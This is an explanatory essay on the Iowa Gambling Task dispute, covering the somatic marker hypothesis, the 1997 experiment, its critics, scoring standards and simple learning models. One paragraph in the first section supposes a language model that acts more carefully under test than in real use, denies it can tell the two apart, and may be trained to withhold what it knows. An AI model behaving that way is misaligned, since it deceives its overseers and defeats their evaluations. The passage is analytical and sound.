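# Inferring hidden knowledge from choices: what the Iowa Gambling Task dispute teaches about people and AI models

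## The card game and the claim that people choose well before they know why

People sometimes act on information that they do not report. A chess player may reject a move without being able to say what is wrong with it, and a witness who knows where the money is may avoid talking about it. Researchers can assess what such a subject knows by scoring what it does (a choice measure) or by scoring what it says it knows, in answer to questions or on rating scales (a report measure). If one measure indicates knowledge and the other does not, the result is called a dissociation.

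When a subject's choices look informed but its reports do not, the subject may be unable to report the information, because the information steers its behaviour without reaching the process that produces its statements. Or it may be able to state the information but hold it back, perhaps to conceal something, perhaps only because it is unsure or bored. These cases can look identical from the outside, but they call for different remedies. A better question or a reward for candour may draw out information the subject is withholding, but won't help if the subject is unable to report it.

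The best-studied human example is the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced in 1994. Three years later, the Iowa group reported that healthy players begin to make good choices before they know which choices are good. The claim became influential, but other researchers have since disputed almost every step of the reasoning behind it. The dispute is useful beyond card games because anyone who infers hidden knowledge from behaviour, in a person or an AI model, has to take the same steps in reasoning.

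### The game

The Iowa group built the game for patients whose trouble no existing laboratory test could detect. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) described E.V.R., a man with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. He had perfect scores on a standard test of mental flexibility, and he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas posed to him verbally about as well as healthy people did. But in his own life he kept deciding against his interests and did not learn from the results. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), adds that his injury followed a brain tumour and that he tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. The Iowa group wanted a task with the uncertainty, rewards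 and punishments of such decisions.

The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks that look the same, and tries to make as much profit as possible. The player turns over one card at a time and can choose any deck each time. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty, but the player learns both amounts only after turning the card. The experimenter stops the game after 100 cards but does not tell the player that number in advance.

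Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs card by card. The first ten cards of each deck work like this:

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on card 9 | −$250 |
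| C | $50 | $50 each on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, on card 10 | +$250 |

On average, the player loses $25 on a card from A or B and earns $25 on a card from C or D. The number of losses doesn't distinguish the good decks from the bad ones, since A and C both have five losses in ten cards and B and D both have one. But every card from A or B shows a larger win than a card from C or D. A player who turns only the first eight cards of deck B wins $800 and loses nothing. Any card from C or D is an advantageous choice under the designers' payoffs, but a player's own experience may rank the decks differently early on, which complicates the scoring.

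Bechara and colleagues also checked whether players could calculate what each deck paid overall. They asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and none of them could give net figures for the decks. The researchers concluded that players have to rely on an estimate of which decks are risky and which are profitable. That seems right, but the finding is weaker than it may sound, because someone can know that deck B is bad without knowing that it loses $25 a card.

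In the 1994 study, 44 healthy players sampled all the decks, preferred A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and other patients with similar damage began the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of them with memory defects, played like the healthy group. E.V.R. took the test four times over several months without improving.

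These patients did seem to mind losing. After a big loss they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players do, but they returned to it after a few more cards. The researchers also tried a variant in which the punishment came at once and the reward came later, and the punishment influenced the patients more. Whichever outcome came sooner seemed to control their choices. Bechara and colleagues saw two plausible explanations. Perhaps the patients could not hold a future outcome in mind long enough to reason about it. Or perhaps they could, but the outcome was not marked as good or bad and so did not influence their choice.

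### The somatic marker hypothesis

The second account is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is an emotion-related bodily signal, conscious or not, that marks an option as good or bad. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. A person meets a certain kind of situation and has an emotional reaction to how it turns out. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that emotion.
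2. When a similar situation comes up, the person recalls the relevant facts, and the stored link reactivates the emotion. Sometimes the body really changes. Sometimes the brain skips the body and produces the pattern that such a change would have caused, which Damasio calls the "as if body loop".
3. The reactivated state attaches to the option that the person is considering. If the person is aware of it, it works as an alarm or an incentive. If not, it works as a covert bias on the choice, possibly through a neurotransmitter such as dopamine.

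According to this idea, when a player considers deck B, the earlier loss of $1,250 brings back some unease, and the player picks another deck, perhaps without noticing the unease. Damasio thinks markers make reasoning manageable by ruling some options out early. Without them, he writes, "options and outcomes become virtually equalized", and the person has to reason through every combination, slowly and with many errors. This would explain why E.V.R. made such bad decisions despite knowing so much.

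A player might be unconscious of two things that are easily confused: the emotional signal, or marker, and the facts about the decks. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues insisted on this distinction in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, a 2005 reply to critics. They wrote that their hypothesis is centrally about emotional signals assisting thought, whether or not the person is conscious of the signals and whatever the person knows about the situation. On that reading, the hypothesis could be true even if every player knew exactly which decks were good from card 20 onwards. The 1997 experiment became famous for the stronger claim that people choose well before they know why.

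### The 1997 experiment

Bechara, Hanna Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio published the experiment as *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage played the game while the researchers recorded their choices, their own accounts and their skin conductance responses. These responses are brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance, which researchers use as a sign of arousal. The most important responses came in the five seconds before a player selected a card, while the player was still deciding.

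To find out what the players knew, the experimenters interrupted the game after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Each time they made the same two requests. The first was "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and the second invited the player to describe any feelings about it. From the answers they divided each healthy player's game into periods:

- A short pre-punishment period, before the player had lost any money.
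- The pre-hunch period, from about card 10, when the player had met some losses but professed no idea of what was going on.
- The hunch period, from about card 50, when the player guessed that A and B were riskier but was not sure.
- The conceptual period, from about card 80, when the player could say which decks were good and which were bad, and why.

The card numbers are averages over very few people. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013), a replication that recorded skin conductance, reports that in the original study the hunch period began between cards 30 and 80 and the conceptual period between cards 60 and 90.

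According to the 1997 paper, the healthy players started to prefer the good decks during the pre-hunch period, when they also began to show skin conductance responses before risky choices. Thirty per cent of the healthy players never reached the conceptual period but still chose advantageously. The patients responded to wins and losses after turning a card, but they never developed the anticipatory responses. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them. The paper concludes that in healthy people "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does", and that without such biases conscious knowledge may not be enough.

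The experiment seemed to show a dissociation in both directions, with healthy players choosing well before they could explain why and some patients choosing badly even though they could explain which decks were better. The patient result comes from only three of six patients, but unlike the result for healthy players, it does not depend on how well the questions detected knowledge, because those three patients stated what they knew.

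The result for healthy players is weaker. All of them, including the 30 per cent who never reached the conceptual period, reached a hunch, and a hunch that C and D are safer is enough to pick those decks. The claim that people choose well before they know why therefore depends on the pre-hunch period. Maia and McClelland (2004) pointed out in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that the preference for the good decks in that period was not statistically significant. Fernie and Tunney add that the difference in anticipatory skin conductance between good and bad decks was never significant either. The best-known claim from the experiment thus had the least statistical support. This does not show that the early preference was an accident, because with ten players a real effect could easily miss significance.

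### Three premises

Suppose, though, that the early preference had been large and beyond doubt. The players pick C and D, and when asked they profess no idea of what is going on. To conclude that they know which decks are better and cannot report it, one needs three premises:

1. The choices require the knowledge. A player without it would not choose in this way.
2. The report test would have found the knowledge if the player could report it.
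3. The choice measure and the report measure concern the same knowledge.

Players might make these choices without knowing which decks pay in the long run. A player who follows the crude rule of avoiding a deck for some time after a large loss may well end up with more cards from C and D, because the largest losses are in A and B. Luck can also produce this pattern over a short stretch of cards.

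The report test may lack sensitivity, meaning that it may fail to detect knowledge players have. The prompt "Tell me all you know" leaves players to decide what is worth mentioning. Maia and McClelland note that such a question may not bring the relevant facts to mind, that players may keep quiet about tentative ideas, and that how much they volunteer may depend on their personality or engagement. Suppose all ten players have some idea of the good decks by card 30, but the open question draws it out of only four. The experimenter will then wrongly record the other six as choosing well without knowing why. Maia and McClelland did find far more knowledge when they asked specific questions about each deck.

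The requirement that both measures concern the same knowledge is easier to overlook. A player needed only a preference for deck C to pick it, but to count as having reached the conceptual period, the player had to identify the good and bad decks with certainty and explain what made them good or bad. Many people could have the preference without the explanation, just as someone can know which of two restaurants is better without being able to say why. A researcher who compares the choices with the full explanation will therefore find a gap even when the player can report everything the choices required.

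"Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy" (1997) interpreted players' silence as inability to report, and the players had no obvious motive to hide anything. But that interpretation assumes a willing subject as well as a good question. A player who keeps a half-formed guess to himself already weakens the assumption of willingness a little. It would be false for a subject with a reason to conceal what it knows, however well the experimenter phrased the question.

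A language model produces behaviour that researchers can score as choices, such as which answer it gives or which tool it uses, and it also produces statements about what it knows. These may conflict. A model might act more carefully in a test than in real use and yet deny, when asked, that it can tell the two apart. Calling this latent knowledge (information that a model holds and can use but does not state when asked) requires the same three premises as the claim about the card players: that the careful behaviour depends on recognising the test and not on some incidental feature of the prompt, that the question could have drawn the information out, and that the question was about the information the behaviour used. The silence also has the same two possible explanations. Training may leave a model without any means of putting the information into words, or it may reward the model for keeping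 the information back. The analogy has limits. A model has no skin conductance to record, and developers can train its statements about itself directly, which nobody did to the players in Iowa. However, researchers can run a model repeatedly from exactly the same starting point and examine its internal activations as it answers, whereas a person can play the game for the first time only once.

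## Deciding which choices count as evidence of knowledge

Researchers have to decide which choices were good before they can ask whether a player needed knowledge to make them. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players never see the designers' payoff schedule, which seems to determine which choices are good, and early in the game their own results often make the worse choices look better.

### Two standards of the right choice

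The 1997 experiment used the designers' standard, which counts C and D as the good decks throughout. Maia and McClelland used an experience-based standard instead. Before each card, they calculated the player's mean net outcome so far from each deck, and they counted the choice as advantageous if it came from one of the two decks with the highest means.

These standards can classify the same choice from deck B in opposite ways. After eight cards, all of them wins, the player's mean for the deck is +$100. The ninth card brings a $1,250 loss, the worst single result in the first ten cards of any deck, and lowers the mean to (900 − 1,250)/9, or about −$39. After the tenth card it is −$25, the deck's long-run figure. Taking the ninth card is a bad choice under the designers' standard. It is a good one under the experience-based standard, despite the loss, because everything the player had seen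 up to then favored deck B.

The comparison with the other decks matters too. Suppose a player takes the four decks in strict rotation. The payoffs that Chiu and colleagues list give these means:

| Cards taken from each deck | A | B | C | D | Two best decks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$100 | +$100 | +$50 | +$50 | A and B |
| 5 | +$10 | +$100 | +$30 | +$50 | B and D |
| 8 | +$19 | +$100 | +$31 | +$50 | B and D |
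| 9 | $0 | −$39 | +$28 | +$50 | C and D |
| 10 | −$25 | −$25 | +$25 | +$25 | C and D |

This player's 34th card is the ninth from deck B. Until then, B is always one of the two best decks, and C never ranks higher than a tie for second. So for the first third of the game, the two standards lead to opposite judgments about B and mostly opposite ones about C.

The same thing happens to real players, though they don't rotate through the decks so neatly. By card 20, one woman in the 2004 experiment, participant 36, had taken eleven cards from B, including the big loss, and three from each of the other decks. Her mean results per card were +$50 for A, +$50 for D, +$33 for C and −$14 for B. If she had then picked C, the choice would have been good by the designers' standard but bad by her own record. By card 30 she had met a second loss on A, and from then on her means were highest for C and D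 every time the experimenters stopped to question her.

The standard therefore also affects when players seem to start choosing well. Imagine someone who tries each deck once, likes the $100 decks, stays with B until the $1,250 loss and then moves to D for good. Under the designers' standard, this player starts choosing well only after the loss, whereas under the experience-based standard, the player was choosing well before the loss and continued to do so. A claim that choices show knowledge before reports do depends on when each first shows it. In this example, changing the standard moves that point for choices by about a dozen cards, even though the choices themselves are the same.

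Maia and McClelland also scored the players' answers by the experience-based standard. At card 20, participant 36 gave her highest rating to deck A. Deck A loses money in the long run, but her rating counts as knowledge of a good deck because A was tied for the best mean she had seen. This makes their result easy to misread. Newell and Shanks's critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), describes it as early awareness of the "good" decks, which a reader could easily take to mean C and D.

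Mixing the standards would be much worse than using either one throughout. A player might pick B on card 12 and tell the experimenter that B is the best deck. Both the choice and the report are right judged by the player's experience so far, and wrong judged by the decks' design. A researcher who scored the choice by experience and the report by design would mark the choice right and the report wrong, and so would find a dissociation created by the scoring.

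Newell and Shanks think it is crucial to judge choices by what the player has experienced, which seems right for inferring knowledge. A player who has seen only wins from B has no information about its loss, so switching to D at that point can't show knowledge of it. The designers' standard still counts the switch in the player's favor.

The experience-based standard also has weaknesses. A plain mean treats a deck tried once the same as one tried thirty times, and an untried deck has no mean. If a player leaves deck B because eight straight wins of $100 seem too good to last, that counts as a bad choice under this standard. So does trying another deck to learn more about it, even if the player knows which deck has paid best. Maia and McClelland suggest that such exploration, or a taste for risk, may explain why their players' answers showed knowledge more often than their choices did. The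 designers' standard is still useful for the separate question of whether a player ends up making money.

### Chance, and one player's lucky draws

Both standards count two of the four decks as good, so a player who picks decks at random will choose well about half the time. That averages ten good choices in 20 cards, but a random player still has about a 6 per cent chance of making 14 or more. If 20 such players each play five blocks of 20 cards, about six of the hundred blocks will reach that level. To someone who looks only at those six, the players will seem to have learned something about the decks.

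The problem is worse when a researcher looks at single cards, because a player choosing at random looks well informed half the time. Maia and McClelland compared what players said at each interruption with the card they had chosen just before it. They asked two simple questions: how good each deck was, and which deck the player would keep if allowed only one. On each question, they found just four cases in which a player had chosen advantageously without giving a matching answer. Two of the four came from the same person, participant 41.

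This player had been drawing steadily from deck B when he met his second $1,250 loss on card 30. From card 31 to card 100 he took 17 cards from A, 18 from B, 16 from C and 19 from D, so exactly half of his 70 choices came from C and D. A player picking at random would produce a spread at least that uneven 96 per cent of the time. Maia and McClelland think he gave up on understanding the game, and that his good choices without matching answers were luck. The number of those choices is consistent with this. If his choices and answers were both random from then on, he would pair a good choice with a wrong answer about one time in four. That predicts about two cases in the seven remaining interruptions, and there were two.

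Chiu and colleagues dispute this reading. They counted his choices over the whole game and got 22, 32, 17 and 29 for decks A to D, which they take as a preference for B and D, the decks that rarely lose. That preference comes mostly from his first 30 cards, when he took 14 from B and ten from D, but only five from A and one from C. He took the remaining 70 almost evenly, with 17, 18, 16 and 19 from decks A to D. So both descriptions are correct for the cards they cover, since a player can start with a clear preference and then drop it.

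It's still a little uncomfortable that Maia and McClelland chose where the random stretch began after looking at his choices, because calling that stretch random explains away an exception to their conclusion. Drawing about equally from each deck also doesn't prove that he was choosing at random, since a player who deliberately rotated the decks would do the same. Over all 100 cards, the same test gives a probability of about 14 per cent, so even the whole game is weak evidence of a preference. Data from one player probably can't show more than this.

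The choice of window matters for groups as well. In the 1997 experiment, the early preference for the good decks appeared in the pre-hunch period, so its size depends on when that period ends. Maia and McClelland ran a second group of 20 players with the original open questions and found that players often voiced a correct hunch and later abandoned it. The pre-hunch period could therefore end at a player's first hunch, or only at a hunch that the player kept. Under the first rule, players reached the hunch period at card 43 on average, and 12 per cent never reached it. Under the second, the average was card 62, and 37 per cent never reached it. Many choices made in between count as pre-hunch only under the second rule.

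With the first rule, which matched the 1997 results more closely, this group did not favour the good decks at all in the pre-hunch period. Newell and Shanks add that another replication, by Wagar and Dixon in 2006, found no such preference either. Because neither replication showed even a tendency towards the good decks, it is less likely that the original preference was real and the sample was just too small.

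### Do healthy players learn the game at all?

The dispute so far has been about when healthy players begin to choose well, but Steingroever, Wetzels and colleagues asked whether they do at all. In *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013), they used two literature reviews and eight data sets to test three assumptions behind the usual interpretation of the game: that healthy players learn to prefer the good decks, that they all play in much the same way, and that they explore first and then settle on the good decks. They concluded that all three may be false.

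In *Performance and awareness in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a reply to Newell and Shanks, Steingroever and Wagenmakers (2014) report that players learned to prefer the good decks in only one of eight data sets. In the other seven, players either learned only to avoid deck A or preferred decks B and D, where losses are rare. Players also kept switching between decks throughout the game, which is odd if they had found the good ones. The choice records of 394 players looked highly individual, and for most of them Steingroever and Wagenmakers could not find a point at which the player seemed to realise that the good decks were better.

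One reason so many earlier studies reported learning is that researchers usually add C and D together and compare the sum with A and B. The players in the 2004 experiment who answered the original open questions took an average of 58.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks, which looks like modest success. But when Chiu and colleagues separated the decks, they found averages of 14.4 cards from A, 27.0 from B, 30.7 from C and 28.0 from D. These players avoided A, but they took almost as many cards from B, which loses money, as from D, which makes money. The group that answered the detailed questionnaire did somewhat better, averaging 22.0 cards from B and 32.6 from D.

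The other reason is that a statistically significant improvement can be small. Steingroever and Wagenmakers point to three groups of healthy players whom Bowman and colleagues tested in 2005. These players improved significantly over the game, yet in the last 20 cards the groups averaged only about 11.5 to 13.25 good choices, compared with ten expected by chance.

An average like 13.25 doesn't show what any one player knew, either. Everyone may have leaned slightly towards the good decks. But in a group of 40, the average would be the same if 13 players chose only good decks and the other 27 chose at random, in which case some players have clearly learned the game and most have learned nothing. Given how much the individual records differ, a mixture of some kind seems more likely than a slight lean in everyone. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Bull, Tippett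 and Addis, 2015) also describes large differences between healthy players, and notes that the usual criteria classify many of them as impaired.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the Iowa Gambling Task has several versions. *Data from 617 Healthy Participants Performing the Iowa Gambling Task* (Steingroever, Fridberg and colleagues, 2015) pools ten studies that used three payoff schemes and between 95 and 150 cards. Only some of the studies paid players according to their results. In one scheme, the cards are shuffled, so deck B's $1,250 loss may come much earlier than the ninth card, and the deck's early advantage may never appear. In another, the bad decks get steadily worse, from a loss of $250 over the first ten cards to $1,000 over cards 51 to 60, while the good decks slowly improve. Sixty good choices in 100 are probably weaker evidence of knowledge in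 that version, because the difference between the decks keeps growing.

Newell and Shanks replied that Steingroever and Wagenmakers had overstated their case. In work from Newell and Shanks's own laboratory, players' preference for the good decks was always statistically significant. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in payoffs, in rewards or in whether the experimenter asks about awareness. Their reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about the size of the preference, since a statistically significant preference may still be weak.

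Their other point is stronger. If healthy players barely tell the good decks from the bad ones, the game provides no evidence that unconscious knowledge guides them, because they make no informed choices for such knowledge to explain. The opposite dissociation could still occur, where players can say which decks are better but don't choose accordingly. But those players would be reporting their knowledge, and curiosity or boredom might be enough to explain why they don't use it.

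One version of the original idea could still be true. Players who avoid A and often choose B have learned how often each deck loses, and Newell and Shanks accept that this learning could in principle be unconscious. To test that, a researcher would have to change the standard again and count a choice as informed when it comes from a deck that rarely loses. The researcher would also have to change the questions, because these players' choices never depended on knowing which deck makes money in the long run.

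### Settling the scoring before the first card

Researchers can therefore analyze the same choices in many ways. They can change the standard, combine the decks or separate them, and start counting at card 1 or at card 31. Some combinations of these options will show players making good choices before they can explain why. *The assessment of affective decision-making*, which compares the Iowa game with two other gambling tasks in 184 people, suggests that what such tasks measure may depend on how researchers score them. *Safe models for risky decisions* (2017), a doctoral thesis on the Iowa game, argues that researchers can lower the risk of premature conclusions by following set steps in their analysis.

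Any study that infers knowledge from choices should fix the standard, the chance baseline and the scoring window before collecting data. In the card game, researchers should write down how they will treat ties and untried decks, and apply the same standard to choices and reports. They should also state what random play would produce in a group of that size, both for each deck and for the good decks combined, and specify which cards count, including the rule for when a hunch begins. If a player then seems to give up at card 31, the researchers can still report it, but they should leave the planned score unchanged and look for the same behavior in the next group of players.

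## Testing whether simpler learning explains the choices

A score fixed in advance can show that a player chose well more often than expected by chance, but not that the player knew which decks make money, because people can learn to favour C and D without knowing this. So before treating the choices as evidence of knowledge, a researcher has to check whether a simpler process would also have produced them.

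### One number for each deck

Imagine a learner that keeps a single number for each deck, Q, and adjusts it after every card from that deck:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the net result of the card, and α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between that result and the stored prediction, Q. With α = 0.2, Q moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result. The learner usually picks the deck with the highest Q and occasionally tries another.

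Deck B starts at Q = 0. The first $100 win moves it to 20, the second to 36, and after eight wins it is about 83. The ninth card pays $100 and costs $1,250, so r is −1,150. Q becomes 83 + 0.2 × (−1,150 − 83), or about −163, and the learner leaves B.

If the learner takes the decks in rotation, the four numbers develop like this:

| Cards taken from each deck | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
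| 2 | +36 | +36 | +18 | +18 |
| 5 | −12 | +67 | +17 | +34 |
| 8 | +11 | +83 | +25 | +42 |
| 9 | −21 | −163 | +20 | +43 |
| 10 | −67 | −111 | +16 | −5 |

After ten cards from each deck, both good decks rank above both bad ones, but the Q values are poor estimates of what the decks pay. D earns $25 a card on average, but its Q is slightly negative because its one loss has just come up. The learner has no record of how large B's loss was or how many cards came before it, and it can't tell whether to expect another. It would still score well by the designers' standard from this point on.

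Fernie and Tunney found that real players can also play well with weak conceptual knowledge of the task. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* discusses their data and notes that most of the players had partial knowledge, typically from around the 20th card, and that good play did not require advanced knowledge.

### Is a stored value knowledge?

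In a loose sense, the simple learner's number for a deck is knowledge about that deck. It comes from experience with the deck, differs between decks, and guides the choice. If "knowing that B is bad" means only this, then the simple learner knows it, and a player who works the same way but can't report the number has unreported knowledge.

People usually mean more by knowledge than a stored number. Eight straight losses of $196 would also leave Q at −163, so a learner that has only the number couldn't tell B's history from that one or say how the deck pays. It could use the number for little besides approaching or avoiding the deck. Someone who knows that B is a bad deck can warn a friend about it, or switch to B as soon as they hear that the bad decks have become good.

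Stocco and Fum (2007), in *Implicit emotional biases in decision making*, designed an experiment around that last ability. They had 130 students in Trieste play 40, 60 or 80 cards in the usual way, then 20 more without seeing any results. For those last 20, they told half the students to go on choosing as before. They told the other half that the good and bad decks had swapped, so they should now pick the decks they had been avoiding. Students who knew which decks were good, or just which ones they had been picking, could reverse their choices, but a stored preference would bias them towards the old decks.

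Stocco and Fum scored each block of 20 cards as good choices minus bad ones, using the new payoffs after the switch. They then calculated how far each student's score had fallen from its level just before the blind phase. Because some students had preferred the bad decks, the index counted persistence with either pair. A student who reversed perfectly would score zero. The students who carried on as before averaged 0.94, not significantly different from zero, and those told to reverse averaged 5.12. Since changing one choice from a good deck to a bad one lowers the block score by two points, the groups differed by about two cards in 20.

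That effect is modest, and confusion could explain it without a hidden bias. If a student with a score of +10 found the new instruction confusing and began to pick at random, his score would fall to about zero, and his index would be 10 even though he felt no pull towards his old decks. Stocco and Fum checked the students' confidence for signs of extra difficulty, but it was equally low in both groups. They also looked separately at the students with the most extreme earlier scores. Those told to reverse tended to end up on the opposite side, as people would if they stuck to their old decks. Among the students who had started with the best scores, though, the key interaction was only marginal (p = 0.1).

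So the experiment gives some support to the idea that players can't reverse part of what they learn when asked to. Playing 80 cards rather than 40 made no significant difference to the index, so this part may form early. This learning didn't reliably favor the good decks, since students who had preferred the bad ones also persisted with them.

### Preferring decks that rarely lose

The simple learner above responds to dollars, but a player might respond mainly to how often a deck loses. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes the original reasoning that the good and bad decks are perfectly balanced in loss frequency, because each pair has one deck that loses often and one that loses rarely.

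Loss frequency isn't balanced between the good and bad decks if one counts net results, as Chiu and colleagues do. Each loss in deck C is $50 and comes with a $50 win, so the card breaks even. Over ten cards, A has five net losses, B and D have one each, and C has none. Someone who only wants to avoid losing cards will avoid A and have no reason to prefer D to B.

This explains the 2004 data surprisingly well. The players who answered the open questions took an average of 14.4 cards from A. If they had split the remaining 85.6 evenly among B, C and D, they would have taken about 57 from the two good decks, and they took 58.6. Avoiding A could explain nearly all of their apparent success, even if they had no sense that B loses money. The players who answered the detailed questionnaire avoided A to the same degree, so an even split would have given them about 57 good cards too, but they took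 63.6. They also seem to have learned something about B, which they chose significantly less often than D.

The update rule can also produce this preference. Suppose the learner records only +1 for a net win and −1 for a net loss. After eight wins B's Q is 0.83, and the large loss on the ninth card lowers it only to 0.47, so the learner has little reason to leave. With the same rule and the same α, the learner abandons B if it records dollars but may stay if it records only wins and losses. "Simple learning" therefore covers several hypotheses, and a researcher has to specify which results the learner records.

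Chiu and colleagues think that frequency may be the main influence and the long-run payoff a secondary one. They cite a review in which 58 of 86 studies showed a preference for B. In the 41 of those studies that involved patients, 23 of the healthy control groups took more than 25 cards from B on average. Random play would give 25, so this shows that these groups did not avoid B, but it is weak evidence that they were drawn to it. In 28 of the 41, the usual score still separated patients from controls, so healthy players' choices do seem to depend partly on the payoffs or something correlated with them.

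A preference based on frequency can also be conscious. Participant 36 in the 2004 experiment was able to state her reason for thinking deck B was good, although the reason was a poor one. She explained that she had won a lot at the start and then suddenly lost, but B still looked like a deck where she could win a lot.

### Avoiding large swings

Another possibility is that players dislike results that vary a lot. Over the first ten cards, the standard deviation of a deck's net results, which measures how far they spread around their average, is $135 for A, $375 for B, $25 for C and $75 for D. Both good decks, C and D, vary less than both bad decks. A cautious player could settle on C and D for this reason alone, and would do so just as readily if A and B made money in the long run.

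Most healthy groups' choices don't fit this explanation very well. B has by far the largest swings, so a player who wanted to avoid them should choose it less than A. But players in the 2004 experiment chose B nearly twice as often as A. They had 100 cards in which to discover the swings, although they may not have seen one early on because B looks perfectly steady for its first eight cards.

A better test uses decks in which variance and average payoff don't go together. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* (Wang, Krajbich and colleagues, 2012) used such decks. Players were told what kinds of deck there were but not which deck was which. In the complex version, two decks were good and two were bad, and one deck in each pair had a higher variance. After a player had chosen good decks six to eight times in a row, the computer reassigned the payoffs and the player had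 to start again. Of 36 players, 35 learned to find a good deck and stay with it. Picking the steadier decks in this version would not have earned them more than choosing at random. However, these players had far more information than players of the Iowa game, so the result shows that people can learn the averages, but not that players of the Iowa game did.

Wang and colleagues focused on whether risk aversion could explain why people bet cautiously on choices that turn out to be good. After each choice, the players bet $25 or $50 on it. In a separate task, the players saw the probability that a deck was good before betting on it, so the researchers could measure each person's caution when there was nothing to learn. The researchers then used a Bayesian model, which calculates how likely each deck is to be good from the results so far, to predict what each player should bet in the learning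 game.

The players bet high much less often than predicted. In one condition, they always bet high when the screen showed a 70 per cent chance that the deck was good, but less than 65 per cent of the time when the model calculated the same chance from their results. Players who were cautious in one task were not especially cautious in the other. The correlations were not significant (0.19 in the simple version and −0.15 in the complex one). Wang and colleagues concluded that risk aversion explains only part of the cautious betting, and they suspect that an unconscious feeling of risk contributes to the rest.

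Ordinary forgetting could explain the rest. The Bayesian model uses every past result and weighs each one correctly. A player who has forgotten a few cards will be less sure than the model implies, and will be right to bet less, even without any hidden knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure players' beliefs and that these may have differed from the model's estimates. The caution they measured in the other task can't correct for this, because players had nothing to remember in that task.

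### Choosing a worse deck on purpose

Players also choose decks that they think are worse. A learner that always took the deck with the highest Q might never find out whether a deck it left early was really bad, so some exploration makes sense even for a player with a good idea of the payoffs. The one player in Wang and colleagues' study who did not stick to the good decks said afterwards that he had been picking a bad deck every few cards to beat the game. Judging by his choices alone, he would seem to have kept forgetting which decks were good.

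Exploration mostly makes players look less informed than they are, so it is a reason to distrust low scores. A researcher can test for it by no longer showing players the result of each card. Exploring is then pointless, and an informed player should settle on the decks that seem best. Stocco and Fum told some students to carry on as before for 20 cards without seeing results, and those students' scores didn't show the expected improvement. This is weak evidence against exploration as the reason for their earlier poor choices, because "carry on as before" may have led them to copy their earlier pattern, including the exploration. Telling them to earn as much as possible while the results were hidden would have been a better test.

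The order of choices can also help show why a player switches decks. Someone exploring for information should favour the decks they have tried least, and should explore less as the game goes on. A player who has no idea which decks are good might switch just as often, but without either tendency.

### Failing to give up an early preference

In the original order of the cards, the bad decks look better at first. To do well, a player has to form a preference for these decks and then overcome it. This adjustment is called reversal learning. A person who has trouble with it could fail the Iowa game even if they can foresee consequences or feel uneasy about a risky deck.

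Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this on patients with brain damage. Alongside the usual game, they used shuffled decks in which the losses came early enough that A and B never had their initial advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage did worse than healthy people with the original order, but about as well as them with the shuffled decks.

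The update rule shows why the order could matter so much. If B's large loss came on the second card, Q would fall from 20 to −214, so the learner would never develop a preference for the deck that it then had to unlearn.

Fellows and Farah also tested patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher and further to the side in the frontal lobes. These patients also did badly on the Iowa game, but a reversal deficit didn't seem to explain their scores. Bechara and colleagues accept that dorsolateral damage can impair play, which they attribute to problems with working memory and other cognitive processes. Since two people can get the same poor score for different reasons, the score alone is weak evidence about what either of them lacks.

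The result with shuffled decks is hard for the somatic marker hypothesis to explain. If ventromedial patients choose badly because nothing marks deck B as dangerous, they should have trouble with it whenever its loss comes. Bechara and colleagues responded to the reversal account by arguing that a person needs a "stop" signal to give up a choice that used to pay, and that this signal is emotional, a somatic marker. A reversal deficit would then be one effect of a missing marker. They added that some ventromedial patients do well on simpler reversal tasks and still fail the Iowa game. Many also do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

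The last point is weaker than it looks, because sorting by shape after sorting by colour is a different kind of change from turning against a deck that used to pay, and the two seem to depend on different parts of the prefrontal cortex. The main argument can accommodate the shuffled decks, but only by giving markers a much smaller role than they had in Damasio's original account. Markers would be necessary for overturning a preference, and whether people need them to form one would remain open. The argument also needs evidence of the emotional signal that is independent of the reversal. Otherwise any failure to reverse would count as a missing marker, and no result with reversed decks could count against the theory.

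### Patients who know and do not act

The reversal account must also explain why some patients in the 1997 experiment kept choosing decks they could say were bad. Bechara and colleagues argue that it can't, because a patient who understands that the decks have turned out to be bad has already grasped the change. They think knowledge needs help from an emotional signal to produce the right action, and that these patients lack the signal.

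Patients with ventromedial damage also soon return to a bad deck after a loss. According to Bechara and colleagues, Julie Stout fitted a learning model to such patients' choices and concluded that they relied on the latest outcome rather than the outcomes of all their past cards. This corresponds to a high learning rate in the update rule.

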